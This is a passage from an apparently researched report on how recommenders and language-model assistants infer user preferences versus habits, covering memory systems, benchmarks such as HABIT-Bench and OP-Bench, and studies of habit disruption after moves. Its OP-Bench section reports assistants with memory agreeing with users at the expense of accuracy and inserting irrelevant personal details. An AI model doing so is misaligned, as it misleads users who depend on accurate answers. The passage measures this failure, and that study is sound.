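Milli and colleagues used their survey to build a third timeline from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards political opponents than the engagement-based timeline. But it may also have reinforced users' existing views by showing them more tweets they agreed with. The researchers assembled this timeline after the fact, so they could not observe whether people who used it for months would read less, leave, or change their minds about what they wanted.

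In a 2023 experiment with more than 6,000 people, Khambatta and colleagues compared recommendations based on participants' actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences, meaning what they wished they preferred. The ideal-based recommendations received somewhat fewer clicks, but people who saw them felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. They also said they would be more likely to use it again. Studies of the intention–behaviour gap show that people often don't do what they intend, so the commercial benefit is less certain than the lost clicks.

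Northwestern's university news service (2026) describes a newer, longer study, which covered about 20 million posts over two months and compared an engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" ranking. The diversified ranking demoted people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive discussion more likely to appear. It reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, according to participants' weekly survey answers. This is encouraging evidence that a feed can give up some engagement-driven content without disappointing its users. But the researchers chose what to demote, so the study does not show that a system can learn each user's own goals.

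### Learning from returns and breaks

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look past what people do during a visit and use the times at which they come back. They reason that a useful visit encourages people to return for a long time afterwards, while the pull of a merely moreish one soon fades. In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate of future visits:

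rate of visits = μ + the sum, over past visits, of a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here μ is the person's basic rate of visiting, and s is the time since a given past visit. a₁ depends on how much that visit's content made the person crave more, and a₂ depends on how useful it was. The impulsive effect fades at rate β₁, and the useful effect fades at the slower rate β₂. In their simulations, the researchers set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect had fallen to about 2% of its starting strength and the useful effect to 37%. A quick return could reflect either effect, but a late one is better evidence that the visit was useful. By comparing returns after visits with different content, the method estimates what each person finds useful.

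Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if the content varies sufficiently, the effects fade at different speeds, and what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a recommender that updates after every visit.

In simulations, ranking items by their estimated usefulness gave users the greatest possible benefit. Ranking by engagement gave them roughly half as much once usefulness and moreishness conflicted even slightly. The test favoured the method, because the researchers generated the simulated users from the same model that the method assumes. They have not tested the method on real users.

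Habits are a particular problem for this method because their effects last. When the researchers made the impulsive effect fade as slowly as the useful one, the method could no longer identify what users found useful. A commuter who opens the app on the train every morning will open it tomorrow almost regardless of what it shows her today, so her returns are weak evidence about its content. If videos she found hard to stop watching helped to build that habit, the method could wrongly count them as having lasting usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits long-term addictive behaviour. They expect returns to be better evidence than engagement on average, which may be true even if the method fails for the most habitual users.

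Interrupting people can provide evidence much sooner. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a suggested break gives the reflective system a chance to end the session. People who are still interested will mostly continue, while those who have lost interest will often leave. If many users leave at the break, the feed is probably moreish, and the break has also saved them some time. Autoplay removes chances to stop, so if introducing it lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

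The company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The first user in the example wanted five items and consumed seven, so about two-sevenths of her use was unwanted. Aiming for no unwanted use would be a mistake, because a feed that drives everyone away achieves that. In the example where moreish videos were also more enjoyable, the best feed for the user still led to about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

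### Leaving the correction to users

Users can try to train a recommender by ignoring what they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out what this would require of them. In this model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with each item, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise engagement and uses people's past decisions to infer what kind of user they are.

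Suppose a tempting video holds a user's attention for ten minutes on average and a more rewarding one for four. Even if she always accepts the rewarding videos, the algorithm gets more engagement from the tempting ones unless she accepts fewer than 40% of them (4 ÷ 10). Each time she refuses one, she gives up whatever enjoyment it would have brought, and the better recommendations arrive only later. Changing her recommendations is harder if other users really do prefer the tempting videos, because the algorithm starts from data about all users.

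Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical planning horizon. People who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they want. For those who don't, steering isn't worth the effort, and the algorithm steers them instead. The horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, can shorten it considerably, because people wouldn't bother to click unless they meant it.

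The result is theoretical, and Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to bring their recommendations into line with their stated preferences even when platforms offered controls for this. A newer approach, *CTRL-Rec* (2025), proposes letting users control recommender systems in natural language, which could spare them from communicating through clicks. The researchers who studied X built a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed according to their stated values, but Stanford reports that one of them, Ziv Epstein, warned it could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

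Shirali's model also assumes that people decide each time whether to engage. Someone who taps on the next video out of habit makes no such decision, but the algorithm still counts the tap as one. To steer the algorithm, she would have to notice what she was doing and then keep refusing videos in the setting that prompts her to watch them. An explicit request would be easier, since she could make it once, when she wasn't scrolling.

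## How language-model assistants infer habits and motives, and how well they do it

A user's request to watch fewer videos helps later only if the assistant stores it, finds it at the right moment and gives it more weight than a long record of watching. Assistants built on language models also infer things users haven't told them from chats, browsing histories and screenshots, and write these inferences as sentences. A sentence such as "Enjoys short videos" is easier to read and correct than the numbers inside a recommender, but it may be based on the same ambiguous behaviour.

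### How a repeated action becomes a preference

Most of these assistants extract observations from recorded sessions, store and merge them, and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new request. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example called PACMEM, a memory for AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf.

In PACMEM, a language model splits the browsing history wherever the user seems to change task, then joins related pieces into episodes, each with a title, times and page addresses. The system scores how similar the episodes are in meaning and links any pair that scores above 0.5 out of 1. For each linked group, the language model describes the pattern, such as a favourite site. When a request arrives, the system picks six candidate episodes and six descriptions, and a language model scores each from 0 to 10 for relevance and usefulness. The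 agent receives at most three episodes and four descriptions.

Suppose a system like this processed the orders of the teacher who has noodle soup every Thursday but would rather be cooking. The extraction step would correctly record "ordered noodle soup, Thursday, 7 pm". After 13 such entries, the merging step might produce "prefers noodle soup on Thursdays". This is the first claim about what he wants, but the entries fit "orders noodle soup without thinking" just as well. The next Thursday, the retrieval step would find the description because it concerns dinner, and the agent would put soup in the basket.

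Grouping by topic can also hide a conflict. If the teacher saves recipes every Sunday, those episodes may form a separate group, which the language model describes as "enjoys cooking". The assistant would then record two ordinary tastes and miss the more useful fact that he plans to cook but doesn't.

Some systems use frequency explicitly. *EgoSelf* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for video from wearable cameras. It clusters similar actions, keeps only the frequent clusters, and has a language model summarise them as preferences. The filter is a sensible protection against one-off events, but it could discard the few Thursdays on which the teacher cooked. Wang and colleagues also train their model to predict the user's next interactions, reasoning that the ability to anticipate shows genuine understanding. But the smart pantry could also predict what its user would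 do without understanding why.

Developers can check a description against the log, but this catches only some errors. In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn search and shopping records into short written "personas". They rewarded personas for "truthfulness", which a second language model scored by checking whether the recorded behaviour supported the text. This check could reject "orders soup every day", but it could not accept "likes noodle soup" for the accountant and reject it for the teacher, because their logs are the same. The training also made the personas better at predicting what people would click on or buy the following week, but such predictions don't require telling the accountant and the teacher apart.

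### What ChatGPT and Claude keep

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An older version of memory keeps a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Users can read the summary and type corrections, but it may leave out things that ChatGPT can use. ChatGPT may also list sources under a personalised response, but this list may be incomplete too.

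Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, such as the user's role, current projects, working style and the people in their life. Users can read, edit or delete every topic, so those who check have a better chance of finding a preference that Claude has recorded wrongly.

With both products, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete what the assistant saved from it, so a mistaken conclusion can remain after the conversation behind it is gone. Users can correct an entry, but neither company's help page describes a label for habits a person would like to stop. The teacher would have to add that himself, for example by writing in ChatGPT's custom instructions that he is trying to cook on Thursdays.

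Privacy protections may make an assistant less likely to store some goals than the habits that conflict with them. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religious beliefs or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember when suggesting recipes only if the user has turned on storage of sensitive topics. If the accountant says that her doctor told her to eat less salt, Claude might not save that, but it could still save that she orders noodle soup on Thursdays. Many people will reasonably prefer this default, but it can leave the reason someone wants to change out of their stored profile.

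OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI illustrates the second measure with a user who says they are vegetarian and should then get suggestions that fit. Following stated preferences could help an assistant respect goals the user endorses, but it is a different skill from inferring preferences the user hasn't stated.

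### Why counting is not enough

Yang and colleagues tested that second skill with PersonaTrail, a set of 2,524 requests from 200 simulated users. To create each browsing history, an AI agent carried out tasks on live websites while showing a fixed preference, for instance by always choosing mystery novels. The requests leave out the preference, as in "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy".

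The researchers first tested simple counting. A program that returned the most frequent item in the history named the right preference for only 6.9% of requests involving one website and 13.2% of those involving several. The most frequent clicks were on search buttons, cookie notices and menus. When the researchers identified the relevant sessions for the program, its accuracy reached about 40%. When they also specified the type of preference, such as a genre or a brand, accuracy reached 86.0% for requests involving one website and 77.6% for those involving several.

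The language model Qwen3.6-27B scored 61.9% and 67.0% with neither hint. It must have inferred much of what the researchers had to give the counting program, including which clicks could reflect a preference. This ability is an advance over tallying, and it would help an assistant ignore the many times a user has clicked "accept cookies".

However, PersonaTrail cannot show whether the model would tell a taste from a habit. Each simulated user has one stable preference of each kind, and their repeated choices are designed to express it. The benchmark would count noodle soup as the right answer for the teacher, because none of its simulated users repeatedly does something they would rather not do.

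Agents were worse at acting on a preference than at naming it. With PACMEM, they completed between 22% and 63% of the preference requests involving one website, depending on the language model, and between 6% and 26% of those involving several. Without history, they completed at most 2%. The best result on single websites came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. In most of the failures with PACMEM, an evaluator judged that the agent had received adequate memories.

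### Habits with limits and exceptions

HABIT-Bench, the test by Zhang and colleagues, requires an assistant to do more than identify a repeated choice. It contains 114 synthetic users, 37,152 sessions and 3,328 questions about food, finance, software and travel. For each habit, a hidden record lists the usual action, its scope and exceptions, the period when it holds, and whether the user endorses it. The assistant sees the sessions in order and then picks one of four actions for a new request, so guessing would score 25%.

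In the food histories, each user has seven habits and 130 sessions. Ten sessions are relevant to a typical habit. Three of these show the user repeating the usual choice, two show the limits of the habit, one contains a one-time exception, and one contains a suggestion from the assistant that the user rejects. The rejected suggestion matters because much of a chat log is the assistant's own words, which a system could mistakenly store as the user's wishes.

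In one history, the user considers two ways of cutting raw vegetables in session 12 but doesn't choose. In session 54, the user picks the second, diagonal slivers, and later uses it again. For a shared platter that people will eat from one piece at a time, the user accepts small cubes in separate patches. Later still, the user accepts half-moons for one packed salad and says this should not become a rule. The question is how to cut vegetables for a crudité platter. The answer is cubes, but an assistant that followed the user's usual choice would pick slivers.

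Zhang and colleagues tested eight memory methods with two main language models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The best method, A-MEM, averaged 33.06% across the four subjects with Qwen and 33.61% with GLM. Searching the old sessions for relevant text did almost as well, at 32.50% and 33.21%. Compressing the whole history worked much better than any memory method with GLM, averaging 41.98%, but not with Qwen, where it averaged 30.99%.

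The researchers also gave Qwen information a real assistant would lack. In one condition, it received the sessions the benchmark's designers had marked as evidence. In another, it received the hidden habit record and the required action.

| What Qwen3-235B-A22B received | Food | Finance | Software | Travel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22% | 24% | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| Memories from A-MEM | 43% | 22% | 26% | 41% | 33% |
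| Compressed history | 48% | 21% | 22% | 33% | 31% |
| The marked evidence | 58% | 43% | 39% | 56% | 49% |
| The habit record and required action | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Part of the difficulty is finding the evidence. With a smaller Qwen model, the memory methods whose sources the researchers could trace returned at least one relevant session in their first five results for only about 40% of questions. On average, those five results covered 11–14% of the sessions marked as evidence. But giving the larger model all the marked evidence raised its average only from 33% to 49%. About half of its answers were still wrong, so even with the right sessions it often failed to work out what the user's habit was or whether it applied.

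The last row of the table cannot distinguish between those two failures. The model was given the required action as well as the habit record, so its near-perfect score shows mainly that it could match a known action to one of four options. Testing the model with the habit record alone would show whether it could apply a habit once it knew the habit's limits.

The logs seem to contain enough information for people to answer most of the questions, at least once someone has gathered the relevant sessions for them. Two reviewers answered a sample of the questions from packets of these sessions, without seeing the answer key. Their answers matched the key on virtually all the food, finance and software questions and about 89% of the travel questions. These figures exclude questions they left blank, which included some travel questions where no answer was clearly right.

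The scores may understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. Most finance and software questions combine two habits, and the rest combine three. In one finance example, the four options pair two ways of handling a missing bank card with two ways of reviewing an account. A model that got each part right 65% of the time, independently, would choose the right pair only 42% of the time. Many questions also depend on a user choosing "the second option" long after an assistant listed the options, which is an odd way to reveal a habit. The histories are synthetic, and real users' clues may be clearer in some cases and far messier in others.

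The choice of models also limits the results. Neither Qwen3-235B-A22B nor GLM-5.3-Flash is among the strongest models of late 2026. Size alone made little difference within the Qwen family, where A-MEM averaged 29% with a version about one-sixtieth as large, but newer models may be better at combining scattered evidence.

Better scores on HABIT-Bench would show that an assistant can learn a user's defaults and when to set them aside, but not that it can recognise an unwanted habit, which the benchmark's definition excludes. Testing a case like the teacher's soup orders would require a different kind of question, in which the history strongly supports one action but the user would want help with another.

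### Memories that intrude

An assistant can store something true about a user and still apply it where it doesn't belong. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalisation and test for three forms of it. An assistant may bring up personal details unrelated to the question, agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, or give nearly the same answer to different questions. The test has 1,700 items built around 20 people's long conversations. In one item that tests for unrelated details, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS.

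Adding memory lowered every system's score on this test, by between 26.2% and 61.1% relative to the same model without memory, across six language models and four memory methods. With GPT-4o-mini, the score on plainly irrelevant items fell from 99.9 without memory to 77.6 with a simple search of past conversations, and to 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system.

Retrieval caused part of the problem, because memory systems returned something even when nothing stored was relevant. Relative to length, the language models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is the weight a model places on different parts of its input. It is only a rough guide to what caused an answer, but the pattern fits the results.

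Searching for similar memories can make the error more likely when a question resembles a habit but isn't about it. If the accountant asks which soup to take to a neighbour with a cold, the search is likely to retrieve her own Thursday order because it mentions soup, even though it is little help in working out what the neighbour would like. On test questions of this kind, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 without memory, 59.0 with simple search and 36.6 with MemOS, another elaborate system.

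These comparisons favour having no memory, since an assistant that knows nothing about a user cannot mention irrelevant facts about them, so the benefits of memory have to be measured separately. MemOS, which intruded more than simple search, also scored higher on a test of recalling past conversations (77.9 against 48.7). But Mem0, a third system, recalled very little and still intruded more than simple search, so intrusive behaviour is not always a side effect of good memory.

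The score for repetition is also debatable. Hu and colleagues calculate it as:

repetition score = 1 − average similarity between answers

If a user's answers to related questions have an average similarity of 0.4, the score is 0.6, and higher is better. But a vegetarian who asks for six dinner ideas should get six vegetarian dinners, and the score could penalize some of that consistency. Repetition items make up just over half of the test.

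Hu and colleagues tried several remedies, including having the model check whether each memory was relevant before answering. The strongest improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20% but reduced recall of past conversations by up to 8.5%. Gentler ones preserved recall but improved the score by at most 6.7%. They tested models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, so the size of the problem in current products may be quite different.

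### Inferring why people do things

The systems described so far mainly learn what a user does or chooses. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer why. Their method starts with factual observations from chats or screenshots. A language model searches one day's observations for recurring patterns and conflicts, then writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group of observations. In the next round, it looks for links among the daily insights across several days. One observation can support several insights, and the system records which evidence led to each conclusion.

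In the paper's example, Amy asks ChatGPT to make her academic writing more theoretical, then rejects the result as pretentious. The method links this to other edits and infers that she wants to appear theoretically sophisticated but worries about seeming inaccessible. A system that grouped her requests by topic might have stored only that she uses ChatGPT to revise papers.

Behaviour latticing is naturally compared with General User Models, the system by Shaikh and colleagues that records inferences about a user with confidence scores. Both can learn from screenshots, and Zhao and colleagues reuse the screen recorder from General User Models. General User Models retrieves related material and revises its propositions as new observations arrive. Behaviour latticing can connect observations that have no obvious similarity, and each round must interpret the previous round's conclusions. It does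 not attach confidence scores to its insights, which is a disadvantage because its insights are more speculative.

General User Models recorded that one participant used a timer website as part of his work routine. Behaviour latticing inferred that the same participant's productivity tools showed an intention to work but did not always direct what he did, and that he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up. The second statement could be much more useful to an assistant because it describes a gap between intention and action that a list of preferences would miss.

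Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements from both systems, giving 174 ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, the latticing statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, compared with −0.37 for the General User Models statements. The latticing statements scored lower on accuracy, averaging 1.30 compared with 1.72. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

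A second study tested whether the insights led to better help. Twelve other people let an agent called Dawn observe their computer use for at least four days. Dawn used the first three days to infer motives and the last to find tasks it could help with. Participants then rated 140 proposed actions, half guided by the insights and half by ordinary information about the task. For a student preparing a research presentation, the ordinary version proposed an outline, while Dawn proposed a list of questions her examiners might ask. Dawn had inferred that she used AI partly to manage the pressure she felt over gaps in her knowledge.

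On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave Dawn's proposals 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs and the ordinary ones 3.84. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that an assistant can attend to motives without becoming less practical. But participants were mostly judging proposals that had not been carried out. When the agent attempted a sample of them, it completed 72%, and participants rated the quality of the work as mediocre. The study was too short to show whether the help changed what people did.

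### Whether a plausible motive is a true one

Participants often found the insights striking. One said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Their agreement is good evidence that the insights made sense to them, but weaker evidence that the insights identified what caused their behaviour.

People tend to explain habits by moods and needs, as Mazar and Wood's coffee drinkers did when they overrated tiredness as a reason for drinking coffee. Language models learn from what people write, so they may well have learned to explain behaviour the same way. In the latticing study, the system concluded that one participant browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work. She rejected this, and Zhao and colleagues say the system had read too much into behaviour she was not conscious of. Another user with the same habit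 might have accepted the explanation, because stress is a familiar reason for looking at a phone.

Some insights are also broad enough to fit many people. One insight rated accurate was that a participant pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which could describe a large share of students. Researchers could check for this by mixing in insights written about other participants. If people rated those nearly as accurate as their own, the ratings would be weak evidence of how well the system had understood each person.

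A stronger test would compare what different explanations predict. If work pressure causes the browsing, it should fall on easy days and rise before deadlines. If sitting down at the desk triggers it, it should continue on easy days and fall when the person works somewhere else. Four days of screenshots may not include changes in both workload and location. The limits of inference from behaviour apply to a fluent explanation as much as to a utility function. Another participant was recorded during spring break, and she said several insights described who she was that week, not how she saw herself in general.

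Correctly identifying a conflict does not show which side the person would endorse. The system detected that one participant's time cooking with friends competed with his research, and implied that this was a problem. He briefly wondered whether he cooked too much. On reflection, he agreed that the two competed for his time but saw nothing wrong with the cooking.

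## What life transitions do to habits

Moving home, starting a new job or having a child takes away many of the situations that trigger a person's habits. According to the habit discontinuity hypothesis, when a change of setting disrupts a habit, people become more likely to think about what they are doing, at least for a while. *Context change and travel mode choice* (Verplanken, Walker and colleagues, 2008) combines this hypothesis with the idea that values central to a person's view of themselves guide behaviour more when something brings those values to mind. Together, they predict that people who have just moved will act on their values more than people with the same values who have stayed put.

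The evidence suggests that habits often lose some of their hold after a move, but people's circumstances and goals tend to change at the same time. The choice model goes further, because its habit term drops out in a new setting and only the value term remains. If that were right, an assistant could learn more about someone's goals from a few weeks of behaviour after a move than from years of behaviour before it.

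### Lost triggers, new constraints and new goals

Suppose the teacher who orders noodle soup every Thursday moves to a flat across town, and the orders stop. Perhaps sitting down on the sofa at seven used to trigger the order, and the new flat has no sofa yet. Perhaps the restaurant doesn't deliver to his new address. Or he may have moved in with someone who loves cooking, and now wants to cook more than he used to.

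Each explanation fits his log, but they lead to different predictions. If he has only lost a trigger, the orders may resume when he buys a sofa. If the restaurant is too far away, they may resume when it extends its delivery area. If he wants something different now, neither change should bring them back for long.

Gardner and colleagues make a similar distinction between removing a habit's trigger and making the action harder. Someone who gambles online out of habit may come across fewer triggers after becoming a parent. If the casino's payment system fails instead, the person can't gamble but still feels the urge to.

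Many transitions change a person's cues, finances and goals at once. Retirement removes the commute that prompted a coffee at the station, a smaller income makes the coffee harder to afford, and a person with free mornings may want to spend them differently. The main tests of the hypothesis concern moves and commuting. Applying their numbers to retirement or parenthood would be rash, because these may change people's money, sleep and obligations far more than a move does.

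### Students who changed university

In *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) followed 115 students transferring to a new university. About a month before term and again four weeks into it, the students reported how often they exercised, watched television and read a newspaper, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they intended to do each. The researchers scored each habit by multiplying how often a student did it by how stable the setting was, each on a scale from 0 to 3. A student who exercised daily in the same gym would score 9, while one who exercised daily but rarely in the same place would score 3.

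The table shows how much more often students did each activity for each extra point of intention, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A figure near zero means intentions made little difference.

| Activity, and what changed | Strong habit, little change | Strong habit, more change | Weak habit, little change | Weak habit, more change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (the setting as a whole) | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
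| Television (the place) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper (whether roommates read one) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In a familiar setting, students with strong habits behaved much the same whatever they intended. When the setting changed, students with equally strong habits followed their intentions at least as closely as students who had never had the habit. A move disrupted some habits more than others, because different aspects of the setting mattered for different activities. A new place disrupted exercise habits, while a change in whether students read alone or with others disrupted newspaper habits.

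The clearest results come from 12 analyses covering three activities and four kinds of change. Change disrupted strong habits in seven of them, though one of those results was only marginally significant. When the researchers measured habit by frequency alone, the effect appeared in just one of the 12. This fits the theory, since frequent behaviour need not be habitual, but the result therefore depends heavily on one way of scoring habit. An assistant that relied on frequency would have missed nearly all of these disruptions.

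The students reported their new intentions and their new behaviour in the same questionnaire, so some may have inferred their intentions from what they had been doing. That can't easily explain the results in the table, because students with strong habits in familiar settings could have done the same, yet their intentions and behaviour were almost unrelated.

Goals changed too. Students' intentions to exercise before the transfer correlated only 0.13 with their intentions afterwards, and only 0.11 with how much they then exercised. If an assistant had stored "intends to exercise" in July, that record would have been almost useless by October. On average, students also became keener to read a newspaper, probably because the new university had a popular student paper, and less keen to watch television, perhaps because they had more work.

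Wood and colleagues checked whether these new intentions could explain the broken habits. Intentions shifted about as much in students with weak habits as in those with strong ones, so the new intentions could not be the whole explanation. The researchers also found no consistent sign that students had deliberately chosen settings that would help them drop a habit. However, students with strong habits tended to end up in settings like their old ones, perhaps because they sought them out. The students whose settings changed were therefore not a random group, and a sample of 115 is too small to rule out subtler kinds of choice.

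### Driving to work after a move

Verplanken and colleagues (2008) tested whether people act on their values more after moving home. They compared employees at an English university who had moved in the past year with those who had not. Among environmentally concerned employees, those who had recently moved drove to work less often. The sample was 433 people at one employer in a well-off area, and the researchers called the 12-month cut-off arbitrary.

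Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina (2016), in *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, repeated the test with survey data from 18,053 working people across the UK. They estimated the chance that a person usually drove to work alone, adjusting for age, gender, income, social class and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. "Weak" and "strong" refer to environmental attitudes one standard deviation below and above the average.

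| Time at current address | Weak environmental attitudes | Strong environmental attitudes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
| 12 months | 63% | 55% | 8 points |
| 10 years | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

Behaviour matched attitudes most closely just after a move, as the hypothesis predicts. But the effect is small, and attitudes still made some difference after ten years, although Thomas and colleagues conclude that they matter only after a recent move. We also can't tell from the table how long the effect of a move lasts, because the researchers used the logarithm of time in their model, which makes any trend look steepest in the first months.

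The survey also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through a move. People who have just moved may differ from long-settled residents in ways the adjustments missed. Some may have moved because of their values, such as to live near a station and give up driving. In that case, the wish to drive less would have caused both the move and the new commute, even if the move did not disrupt a habit. This alone would not explain why the difference shrinks over time, unless people who chose a home for its commute later changed jobs.

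Even people with weak environmental attitudes were less likely to drive alone soon after a move. Temporary circumstances might explain this, since green values hardly can. The researchers counted a lift from a housemate as an alternative to driving, so a newcomer who had not yet bought a car could look in the data like someone who had given one up.

### Testing the window with an experiment

Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, tested an intervention promoting sustainable behaviour in a field experiment with 800 people. Half the households had recently moved, and the researchers matched them with households that had not. Some people in each half received the intervention, and the rest received nothing. Participants reported how often they did 25 things that affect the environment, and again eight weeks later. The intervention worked better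 on recent movers, even after the researchers allowed for differences in past behaviour, habit strength, intentions and values. The advantage seemed to last for about three months after a move.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because it compares people who received the intervention with similar people who did not. However, the outcomes were self-reported, and people who have just received advice on green living may exaggerate how much they have changed their behavior. That would distort the findings about moving only if recent movers exaggerated more than everyone else. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to move.

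The result also poses a problem for an assistant, because it shows that recent movers are easier to influence, not that they act more in line with what they want. Someone who responds to a leaflet about recycling in their first month may respond just as readily to a delivery app's welcome offer, in which case their behaviour that month would partly reflect whoever reached them first.

A smaller study casts doubt on the idea that a move brings values to mind. Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon (2019), in *Habit Discontinuity and Student Travel Mode Choice*, surveyed 250 UK students before the summer and again in the autumn, by which time 153 had moved house. Movers took up walking or cycling more than other students, but plans reported before the move explained the whole difference. The researchers found no sign that students' values affected whether a move changed how they travelled. On this evidence,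 a move may mainly help people do what they already meant to do.

The null result on values is weak evidence, because the study was too small to detect a modest effect and 73% of the students already walked or cycled. The finding about plans may also have another explanation. About three-quarters of the movers had signed for their new house before they answered the first questionnaire, so some may have planned to walk because they knew the new route would suit it. Haggar and colleagues allowed for changes in distance, but a route can also become easier because it is flatter or safer.

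Haggar had earlier interviewed 29 commuters for a doctoral thesis, *Habit Discontinuity and Travel Choices*. They gave reasons for how they travelled, but didn't describe habitual travel or any break in it. This is weak evidence against the habit discontinuity hypothesis, since people often overlook habit when they explain what they do.

*Old habits die hard* (Walker, Thomas and Verplanken, 2015) measured how automatic travelling to work felt to staff at an environmental charity, 19 months before it moved to another town and again one week and four weeks afterwards. Travel felt less automatic straight after the move, and the drop was the same whether or not people had changed how they travelled. An employee who drove to both offices would therefore have an unbroken record of driving, even though the habit had weakened. Among those who switched, the old habit faded gradually over the following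 weeks.

### Commuters after an Underground strike

Even a two-day disruption can change what people do. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time and forced many commuters to find another route. The researchers used travel-card records of individual journeys rather than people's memories.

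Every station was open again on 7 February, but in the version published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues report that the strike brought lasting changes, and that a significant fraction of commuters had not been using their best route. If habit had been the only influence, commuters should have gone back to their old routes once the old triggers returned. The changes were larger among people from areas where the Underground map is more distorted. Across the network, distances on the map have a correlation of only 0.22 with distances on the ground, and people regularly pay to ride between two stations that are 260 metres apart.

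The researchers argue that 48 hours is too short to form a new habit, so people who kept a new route had probably learned that it was better. Before the strike, those commuters had consistent records of a route they would have abandoned if they had known about the better one. A repeated entry in a log may therefore reflect ignorance, as well as habit, taste or constraint.

"Lasting" may overstate the finding, because the 2015 version used records that ended on 15 February, only six working days after the strike. Some commuters may have gone back to their old routes in March. The sample also included only people who used the Underground on every working day outside the strike, so anyone who switched to cycling for good would have been excluded.

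### Habits that move with people

A move breaks a habit only if it removes the trigger. When Wood and colleagues studied students' breakfast habits, they could not work out which features of the setting mattered. Talking to the students suggested that this was because many ate breakfast at a particular time of day, a trigger that stays the same when a student changes university. Triggers can also survive a change in the objects involved. Gardner, Arden and colleagues (2023) point out in *Developing habit-based health behaviour change interventions* that someone who flosses after brushing their teeth will probably carry on after buying a new toothbrush, because it seems similar enough to the old one to prompt the same action.

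Some habits also seem to survive larger transitions. Curtin University describes research in which habit and intention independently predicted how active people were as they started university.

A phone goes wherever its owner goes, so a habit of reaching for it at every notification could survive a move to another continent. A habit of scrolling in bed could survive too, if any bed will trigger it. This is awkward for assistants because they mostly observe what people do on screens, and those habits are probably among the least likely to lose their triggers. After a move, a user may have to decide on a new route to work but still open the same video app out of habit during the commute.

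### Why old habits come back

Some psychologists think that when someone stops acting on a habit, the link between situation and action fades, while others think people never unlearn it. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the link weakens without disappearing, so the old situation can still trigger the old action. This would explain why some drivers quickly went back to their cars when temporary road closures ended. It would also explain why people who have changed their diet often report that, months later, they still struggle to avoid lapses in familiar places.

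Suppose the teacher spends a year abroad, cooks every Thursday, then returns to his old flat and orders noodle soup in his first week. The order is poor evidence that he never wanted to cook, because one would expect the same order if he does want to cook and the flat still triggers his old habit. According to Gardner and his co-authors, a single slip rarely undoes a change. The greater danger is that the person takes it as proof of failure and gives up. An assistant would make the same mistake if it replaced "wants to cook" with "prefers noodle soup" after one order.

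Useful habits may return in the same way. Someone who used to exercise at a particular gym might find it easier to start again there than somewhere new. But the 2023 paper lists among its unanswered questions whether a faded habit re-forms faster than a new one forms.

People don't always resume an old habit when the old setting returns. London's commuters had their old stations back within two days, but some kept their new routes because they preferred them. A driver who goes back to driving when a road reopens may do so because it is still the easiest way to work. The assistant therefore has to consider that someone who returns to an old behaviour may have tried the alternative and disliked it.

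### How much behaviour after a transition reveals

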